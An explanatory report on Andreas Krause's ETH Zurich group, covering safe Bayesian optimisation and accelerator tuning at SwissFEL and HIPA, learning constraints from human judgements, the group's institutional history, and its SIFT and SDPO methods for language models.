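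Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy, LoSBO, keeps the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. After a reading $y$ at $x$, it certifies $x'$ if

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. If the reading is 2.5 and the error at most 0.5, the example above comes out as before, with everything up to 2 units away certified. The Gaussian process only chooses which certified setting to test next, so a bad model wastes trials but causes no harm. If $L$ and $E$ are right, safety is certain and not just highly probable. LoSBO has no proof that it will find the best reachable setting, however, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are cases in which it explores badly, though they met none in their experiments.

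LoSBO replaces an assumption that hardly anyone can check with one that some engineers can. People who build a machine may well know how sharply its output can respond to a change in its settings, but if they choose too low a value for $L$, LoSBO is also unsafe.

Successful experiments, which Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge, support using the hand-picked multiplier. A few crashes may also be acceptable if they don't damage the robot. But methods designed for that situation can explore more freely than SafeOpt, which is meant for cases where even one failure is unacceptable.

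### RADDICS

The European Research Council awarded Krause a Consolidator Grant in its 2018 call. These grants are for researchers later in their careers than Starting Grant holders. It funded project 815943, *Reliable Data-Driven Decision Making in Cyber-Physical Systems* (RADDICS). Cyber-physical systems are physical machines controlled by software, such as robots. Fabio Disconzi's website, *Opendata, web and dolomites*, lists a contribution of €1,996,500, about €500,000 more than SCADAPT received, with a start date of 1 January 2019 and a planned end date of 31 December 2023. The final reporting period ran until 30 June 2024.

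In the project summary, *Taking reinforcement learning to a whole new level*, Krause called SafeOpt a breakthrough with "several fundamental limitations" and set out three aims:

- to go beyond Gaussian processes with few inputs, towards neural networks that also estimate their own uncertainty;
- to handle systems whose present state depends on earlier actions, with help from robust control theory;
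- to find a safe starting point in the first place, by combining simulations with real experiments and by learning from demonstrations.

The planned applications were robots, the energy efficiency of photovoltaic power plants, and the tuning of a free-electron laser. Krause's last report describes work on robots and the laser but does not mention photovoltaics. CORDIS credits the project with about 70 publications.

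PACOH, a result in the last report, is relevant to the problem of unverifiable assumptions. It learns the Gaussian process's starting assumptions from data on earlier, related tasks, so the user no longer has to guess them but still has to trust that the new task resembles the old ones.

### Tuning particle accelerators

The free-electron laser was SwissFEL, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Villigen. It accelerates electrons and sends them through rows of magnets called undulators, where they emit extremely short X-ray pulses for experiments. Operators often have to retune it because users want different pulses and the machine drifts.

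SafeOpt works through a grid of settings, and a grid with ten values for each of 40 parameters has $10^{40}$ points. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, avoided such large grids by searching along one line at a time. Their algorithm, LineBO, makes small changes around the best setting so far to estimate which direction raises the pulse energy. It then searches along that direction, using SafeOpt if there is a safety limit, and repeats from the best point on the line. LineBO can get stuck at one tip of a U-shaped safe region because the straight line to the other tip leaves the region, whereas SafeOpt on a full grid could follow the curve.

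*Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL*, a conference paper by Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues from the same year, lists the 40 parameters as 24 target positions for the beam, 5 focusing magnets and 11 undulator gaps. To compare LineBO with Nelder–Mead, a standard search method, on the 24 beam positions, the team deliberately detuned the machine and ran each method twice from the same start. LineBO raised the pulse energy faster and reached a higher final value. In a test with a safety limit, the safe version of LineBO stayed above the limit, while the version without a limit tried settings that fell below it. The safe version also did better overall because it spent no time on very poor settings. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than at the experts' previous setting. The team did only one run with all 40 parameters, which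 reached good values in about the same time.

The safety limit in 2019 was a minimum pulse energy, which matters to scientists using the beam during tuning. Kirschner and colleagues had wanted a limit on stray electrons, which can damage the undulators, but for technical reasons they could not use the loss monitors at the time.

In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues combined readings from 16 loss monitors at SwissFEL into one safety limit. They compared two versions of LineBO with CMA-ES, a popular search method that ignores safety limits. All three reached similar pulse energies, and the team observed no losses even with CMA-ES, so the experiment hardly tested the safety mechanism.

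The institute's proton accelerator, HIPA, was a harder test. Any of hundreds of signals can shut off its beam by exceeding a limit, and the experiments took 224 of them into account. In a first experiment, at low beam intensity, the algorithms adjusted five magnets to reduce beam losses. Nelder–Mead caused a shutdown at step 12 and a version of LineBO without safety limits caused one at step 19, while the safe versions caused none.

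At full intensity, with 16 magnets, CMA-ES caused a shutdown after 50 steps, and one of the safe versions caused one after 110. Another safe version, which chose its own search directions instead of adjusting one magnet at a time, completed two runs without a shutdown. The team had left no safety margin and, to save computing time, had merged the 224 limits into one by always taking the worst signal. Kirschner and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the safe version's shutdown. The worst of many smooth signals can change abruptly when a different signal takes over, which the Gaussian process does not account for. The shutdown could also have come from noise in a signal close to its limit.

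If the first explanation is right, the failure that Fiedler and colleagues later described had already occurred on a working accelerator. Kirschner and colleagues recommend keeping a margin, such as staying 10% below each limit, and using a model that allows for faster changes. Their software also plots the region it classifies as safe, so an operator can object before the next step. They add that no method can guarantee safety if the machine's behavior violates the algorithm's assumptions. HIPA could tolerate the mistake because a separate protection system shut off the beam.

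### H-UCRL: planning with optimism

SafeOpt treats each trial as a separate event, but a robot's next position depends on its last movement. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, carried the optimism of GP-UCB over to such systems with an algorithm called H-UCRL. It learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state $s_n$ and action $a_n$, and then plans with

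$$\tilde s_{n+1} = \mu(s_n,a_n) + \beta\,\Sigma(s_n,a_n)\,\eta_n + \omega_n, \qquad \eta_n \in [-1,1]^p,$$

where $\mu$ is the prediction, $\beta\Sigma$ the width of the confidence bounds, $\omega_n$ random noise and $p$ the number of quantities that describe the state. The planner chooses $\eta_n$ as well as the action, as if it could pick the most favourable outcome within the bounds. If the model predicts that a push will move an arm by 3 cm, give or take 1 cm, the plan may count on 4 cm. The real arm then moves as it moves, and the new data narrow the bounds.

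Curi and colleagues tested this on a hanging pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. When every movement carried a penalty, planners that averaged over their uncertainty left the pendulum hanging because the expected gain did not outweigh the penalty. H-UCRL swung it up reliably. They also proved that, for Gaussian process models, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. With neural networks, the proof requires trustworthy confidence bounds, which such networks do not provide without further adjustment, so the project's first aim made the assumptions harder to satisfy.

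H-UCRL plans for the best plausible outcome in problems that have no safety limit, so it is not a safe method in the sense of SafeOpt, which certifies settings by their worst plausible outcome. According to Krause's last report, the group later extended H-UCRL's technique to problems with constraints.

### Learning limits from people

In SafeOpt, "safe" means that a measurable quantity does not cross a limit chosen in advance. Aligning general-purpose AI is a different problem, because the system must act as people intend across many tasks, and nobody can express everything they intend as numbers with limits. The project came closest to that problem with a method for learning limits from human judgements.

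In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) study problems where the goal is easy to state but the constraint is not. A car maker can compute how fast a controller gets a car to its destination, but only people can tell whether the ride feels safe and comfortable. Each controller is represented by a list of features $x$. The reward $\theta^T x$ is known, the constraint $\phi^T x \le 0$ is unknown, and each question to a person returns a noisy value of $\phi^T x$. The task is to find the controller with the highest reward that satisfies the constraint, using as few questions as possible.

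Their algorithm, ACOL, keeps a confidence interval $[l_t(x), u_t(x)]$ for each controller's $\phi^T x$ and asks questions that reduce its uncertainty about the set

$$\mathcal{U}_t = \{x : l_t(x) \le 0 < u_t(x),\;\; \theta^T x > \bar r\},$$

where $\bar r$ is the highest reward among the controllers already known to be acceptable. Another of the paper's examples, a low-calorie biscuit that 95% of customers must like, makes the idea clear. Suppose tasters have approved a recipe with 120 calories. Nobody needs to know whether they would like one with 150, and a 100-calorie recipe that they clearly dislike is out. Only a recipe below 120 calories with uncertain approval is still worth investigating. When no such recipe remains, ACOL stops, and its answer is correct with high probability. In a driving simulation it needed far fewer questions than the alternatives.

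Lindner and colleagues also argue that preferences should be treated as limits rather than as penalties subtracted from the reward. In their example, a car is rewarded for keeping its speed and penalised for getting too close to others. If three vehicles block the road, the reward may outweigh the penalty, and the car may try to squeeze through. With a hard limit on distance, it stops. A penalty tuned for one task can also be too strong for another, such as pulling over to the side of the road, while the limit can be reused unchanged.

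ACOL may test unacceptable controllers while it learns, and only its final recommendation has to respect the limit. Lindner and colleagues accept this because the controllers run in a simulator at that stage, but it means the method does not provide safe exploration on a real road. ACOL also assumes that the judgements are a weighted sum of the chosen features. If passengers mind a small gap to the car in front only at high speed, someone has to anticipate that combination and add it as a feature.

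## People, posts and current research: the group's place in ETH Zurich

ETH promoted Krause twice while the group's work was turning towards safety. The ETH Board oversees Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and appoints their professors at the request of each institute's president. The Board made Krause an associate professor in December 2014. According to its *16 new professors at the two Federal Institutes of Technology* (2014), he would "further strengthen the bridges between machine learning and core informatics" and play a key role in the Big Data initiative.

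Krause became a full professor in September 2017. By then he was also academic director of the Swiss Data Science Center, which, according to the ETH Board's *10 professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2017), gave him a key role in a national data science initiative. Both announcements describe his research in almost the same words, as provably good methods for optimising submodular functions that had proved useful in medical diagnosis and traffic planning. Neither mentions safe learning, although SafeOpt had appeared two years before the second announcement.

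Krause's group is one of several at ETH that work on machine learning. The computer science department has institutes whose professors lead their own research groups. Krause belongs to the Institute for Machine Learning, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Leading ETH Zurich Scientists appointed Max Planck Fellows at MPI-IS* (2021). Thomas Hofmann, who studies the mathematical foundations of deep learning, is a professor in the same department.

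Krause also teaches many students outside the group. In 2021 the ETH Board reported that more than a thousand students attended his lecture course "Introduction to machine learning". He also helped design ETH's master's programme in data science.

Mojmír Mutný, who worked on tuning the SwissFEL laser, has since become a postdoctoral researcher at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard and now works on language models, including models of proteins. Felix Berkenkamp, who tuned flying robots with SafeOpt, finished a thesis on safe exploration in 2019 with Krause as co-adviser, according to the Dynamic Systems Lab, a robotics group. David Lindner, first author of the paper on learning limits from people, went into AI safety research at Google DeepMind.

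### Posts outside the department

The Swiss Data Science Center, a joint venture of ETH and its sister institute EPFL in Lausanne, gave the group partners for applied work. The centre's page on Krause lists four publications from 2019 to 2025, including the 2022 study of safe tuning at the SwissFEL and HIPA accelerators. The centre now lists Krause under alumni. A 2022 Falling Walls profile still describes Krause as the centre's academic co-director, so Krause probably left the post after that.

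Krause was founding chairman of the ETH AI Center. The centre funds postdoctoral fellowships, and two of its fellows, Ido Hakimi and Thomas Kleine Buening, worked on the group's language-model research. The ETH Board credited Krause with adding more entrepreneurship to the centre's teaching so that more research would reach companies. Krause co-founded one such company, LatticeFlow, an ETH spin-off that works on robust and trustworthy AI.

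In September 2021 the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, made Krause and three other ETH professors Max Planck Fellows. Each was to keep their post at ETH and set up a second group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The institute wanted Krause partly for subjects it lacked, such as reinforcement learning and Gaussian processes.

Krause's second group, in Tübingen, works on reinforcement learning together with causal inference, the study of working out an action's effects from data about what happened. Both are relevant when a system has to learn from records of other people's decisions. If doctors gave a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients, the records may show more deaths among those who took it, even if the drug helps. A program that learned only to predict deaths from such records might advise against the drug. According to the Max Planck Institute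 for Intelligent Systems' *Interactive Learning Group*, the fellowship funds the group, and visitors should use the Zurich group's website as the main one.

The fellowships were initially due to run until April 2025. In a 2026 paper from Krause's group, Frederike Lübeck and Marco Bagatella list both ETH and the Max Planck institute as their affiliations. A joint centre of ETH and the Max Planck Society supported them, so the partnership continued after April 2025, whether or not the fellowships did.

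In June 2021 Krause received the Rössler Prize, ETH's largest research award, worth 200,000 Swiss francs (ETH Zurich Foundation, *Computer Scientist Andreas Krause wins the Rössler Prize 2021*, 2021). In 2023 he joined the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence.

### SIFT: choosing what a language model should read

A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or piece of one. It normally stops learning before anyone uses it. In *test-time fine-tuning*, it trains a little more for each prompt, on a few texts related to that prompt, before answering. The user has to wait while it trains, so the texts should be well chosen. Choosing them is close to the problem Krause started with at Carnegie Mellon, which involved sensors instead of texts.

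The usual method is nearest-neighbour retrieval. A separate program, the embedder, turns every text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The method then takes the texts whose vectors are closest to the prompt's. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong with a prompt that asks for Michael Jordan's age and number of children. The two nearest texts give his age, 61, and his date of birth, 17 February 1963. The second adds nothing to the first, and neither mentions children. Nearest-neighbour retrieval scores each text separately, so a text keeps its high score even after an equivalent one has been selected.

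Their alternative, SIFT, picks the texts that together would leave the least uncertainty about the response. For a prompt $x^*$ and a set $X$ of chosen texts, it measures this uncertainty by $\sigma_X^2(x^*)$, the Gaussian process variance from the sensor papers, with the similarity between two vectors replacing the covariance between two locations. A number $\lambda'$, added to each chosen text's similarity to itself, corresponds to measurement noise. SIFT can therefore calculate how much a text would help before the model trains on it. It selects texts greedily, one at a time.

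Suppose two texts about Jordan's age have the same vector, with a similarity of 0.8 to the prompt. A third text, about the children, has a similarity of 0.6 to the prompt and 0 to the other two. The uncertainty starts at 1. With $\lambda' = 0.01$, one text about age reduces it to $1 - 0.8^2/1.01$, or about 0.37. Adding the second text about age would reduce it only to 0.36, whereas adding the text about the children would reduce it to 0.01. Nearest-neighbour retrieval selects the two texts about age because they are more similar to the prompt.

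With $\lambda' = 10$, SIFT would also select the second text about age. A large $\lambda'$ corresponds to small training steps. After such a step, the model has not yet learned the first text, so repeating its information can help more than adding something new. SIFT may even select the same text several times.

Hübotter and colleagues prove that SIFT's uncertainty approaches the lowest level that the available texts allow. After SIFT selects $n$ texts, $\sigma^2$ exceeds that level by at most a constant times $\lambda' \log n/\sqrt{n}$. Nearest-neighbour retrieval has no such guarantee, because every text after the first may be redundant.

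They also prove that, with high probability, the distance between the predicted and true next-token probabilities is at most $\beta_n\sigma_n(x)$ for every prompt $x$. The proof treats the language model as a simple linear function of fixed vectors, although in practice training changes the whole model. Even for the simplified model, the bound is of little use as a number, because $\beta_n$ grows with roughly the square of the vocabulary size (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2), while the distance can never exceed 1. The theory gives a good reason to reduce $\sigma_n$, but users can't rely on it to judge how far to trust an answer, so the case for SIFT depends on the experiments.

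### How much did the better choice help?

The experiments used the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, patents, scientific papers and other text, with 210 million sequences in its training set. For each test text, the program retrieved the 200 nearest sequences, and SIFT chose 50 of them. The model took one training step on each. The measure was bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

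With the smallest GPT-2 model, nearest-neighbour retrieval reduced this to 78.3% of its value without fine-tuning, and SIFT reduced it to 73.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from test-time fine-tuning itself, which earlier researchers had introduced, and SIFT added almost five percentage points. Training 50 times on the single nearest text, as might happen in a collection full of duplicates, made the predictions a third worse than no fine-tuning.

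Results varied widely around the average. On grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, SIFT reached 53.8% against 84.9% for nearest-neighbour retrieval, and on patents 62.9% against 80.3%. On nine of the 13 kinds of text, its lead over the best alternative was under four points, and on court opinions and mathematics exercises it had no lead.

Hübotter and colleagues also tried putting the texts SIFT chose into the prompt, as many as would fit, but fine-tuning did as well or better. With SIFT and fine-tuning, Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, predicted the Pile better than Gemma-2, which has 27 billion. Predicting text well doesn't guarantee correct answers to questions, and the paper leaves tests on tasks such as writing code to future work.

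Choosing texts with SIFT takes less than 5% longer than plain retrieval with 1,000 candidates. The 50 training steps are the slow part, and they would be wasted on a prompt like "Hello". Hübotter and colleagues therefore propose stopping before step $n$ if the uncertainty $\sigma_n$ exceeds $1/(\alpha n)$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight given to computing time. The rule assumes that $1/\sigma_n$ approximates the improvement so far. They call the uncertainty an accurate predictor of the gain, which seems overstated, since its correlation with the model's error was only about 0.4. On average, though, the gains were roughly proportional to the number of steps taken.

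The paper appeared as a poster at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Jonas Hübotter conceived and led the project, and Krause advised.

### SDPO: learning from error messages

Hübotter also led the group's 2026 work on training language models by reinforcement learning. In the usual method for programming tasks, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a computer tests each one and returns a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, gives every token in a solution the same credit, which is the solution's reward minus the average reward across all the solutions. One wrong character therefore counts against even the correct parts of a solution. If all the solutions fail, every reward equals the average, so the credit is zero and the model learns nothing.

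The computer usually returns more than a pass or a failure. It may report a division by zero, for instance, with the line where it happened. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages in an algorithm called SDPO:

1. The model writes a solution $y$ to a problem $x$.
2. The computer tests it and returns feedback $f$, such as an error message. If another of the model's solutions passed, the feedback includes that too.
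3. The same model reads the problem again, now with the feedback, and calculates how likely each token of its original solution looks in hindsight.
4. Training moves the model without the feedback towards the judgement of the model with it.

At position $t$, the credit for a possible token $\hat y$ is

$$A_t(\hat y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

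where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a token and $y_{<t}$ is the solution up to that point. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$. The model writes code that counts up to and including $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the model had given the "+ 1" in its code a probability of 90% before the feedback and gives it 10% afterwards, the credit there is $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2. The rest of the code looks as likely as before, so its credit stays near zero.

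The main experiment used 131 programming-contest problems and Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. A version of SDPO that averaged the credit over each whole solution scored between GRPO and full SDPO, so part of the advantage came from the feedback and part from the finer credit.

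Hübotter and colleagues point out that 48.8% is also above the 40.5% scored by Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model from 2025. Training used half of each problem's tests and the final score used all of them, so Qwen appears to have been trained on the same problems it was scored on. This makes the comparison with Claude less meaningful, but the comparison with GRPO is fair because both algorithms trained on the same problems.

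SDPO was also tested on science questions and the use of software tools, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right or wrong. There it used the model's own successful answers as feedback for its failed ones. It averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. It was far ahead in chemistry but behind in biology after five hours of training. Its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry example, the GRPO-trained model's output included "Wait" 25 times and a remark that it was going in circles, and its final answer was wrong.

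SDPO relies on the model to recognise its own mistakes, which small models do badly. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, it did worse than GRPO. Misleading feedback can also make it fail. Because the model is its own teacher, errors can compound. When the teacher changed as quickly as the student, training reached a best score of 36.1% but eventually broke down. A teacher that changed slowly avoided the problem.

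SDPO can also keep working on a single hard problem before it has found any solution, which GRPO can't do. The team tested this on nine problems that Qwen solved less than 3% of the time even when given 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for simply trying again and 35.6% for a long conversation that retained the feedback. The sample was small and excluded problems that none of the three methods could solve.

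The paper gives no guarantees for SDPO like those for GP-UCB or SafeOpt. The evidence that SDPO learns well is experimental, and the paper leaves open whether the method could help with alignment in open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer.

Carlos Guestrin, Krause's doctoral adviser and now at Stanford, joined the project in December 2025. It has eleven authors, nine of whom list ETH as an affiliation, while SIFT had four authors. Author lists don't reliably show the group's size, since they leave out people on other projects, but the language-model work clearly needed a larger team than before.

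### Funding after RADDICS

The second European grant, RADDICS, still helped fund SIFT, but the SDPO paper names no European Research Council grant. Hübotter's support came from NCCR Automation, a Swiss National Science Foundation research programme that had also helped fund SIFT. Sweden's Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, the ETH AI Center and the joint centre with the Max Planck Society supported other authors. Krause is also a core principal investigator in a national programme on catalysis, according to NCCR Catalysis' *Rössler Prize and Max Planck Fellowship for Prof. Andreas Krause* (2021).

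Swiss AI, the national initiative that produced the open language model Apertus, provided the computing time for SDPO. This is not evidence that the group helped build Apertus.
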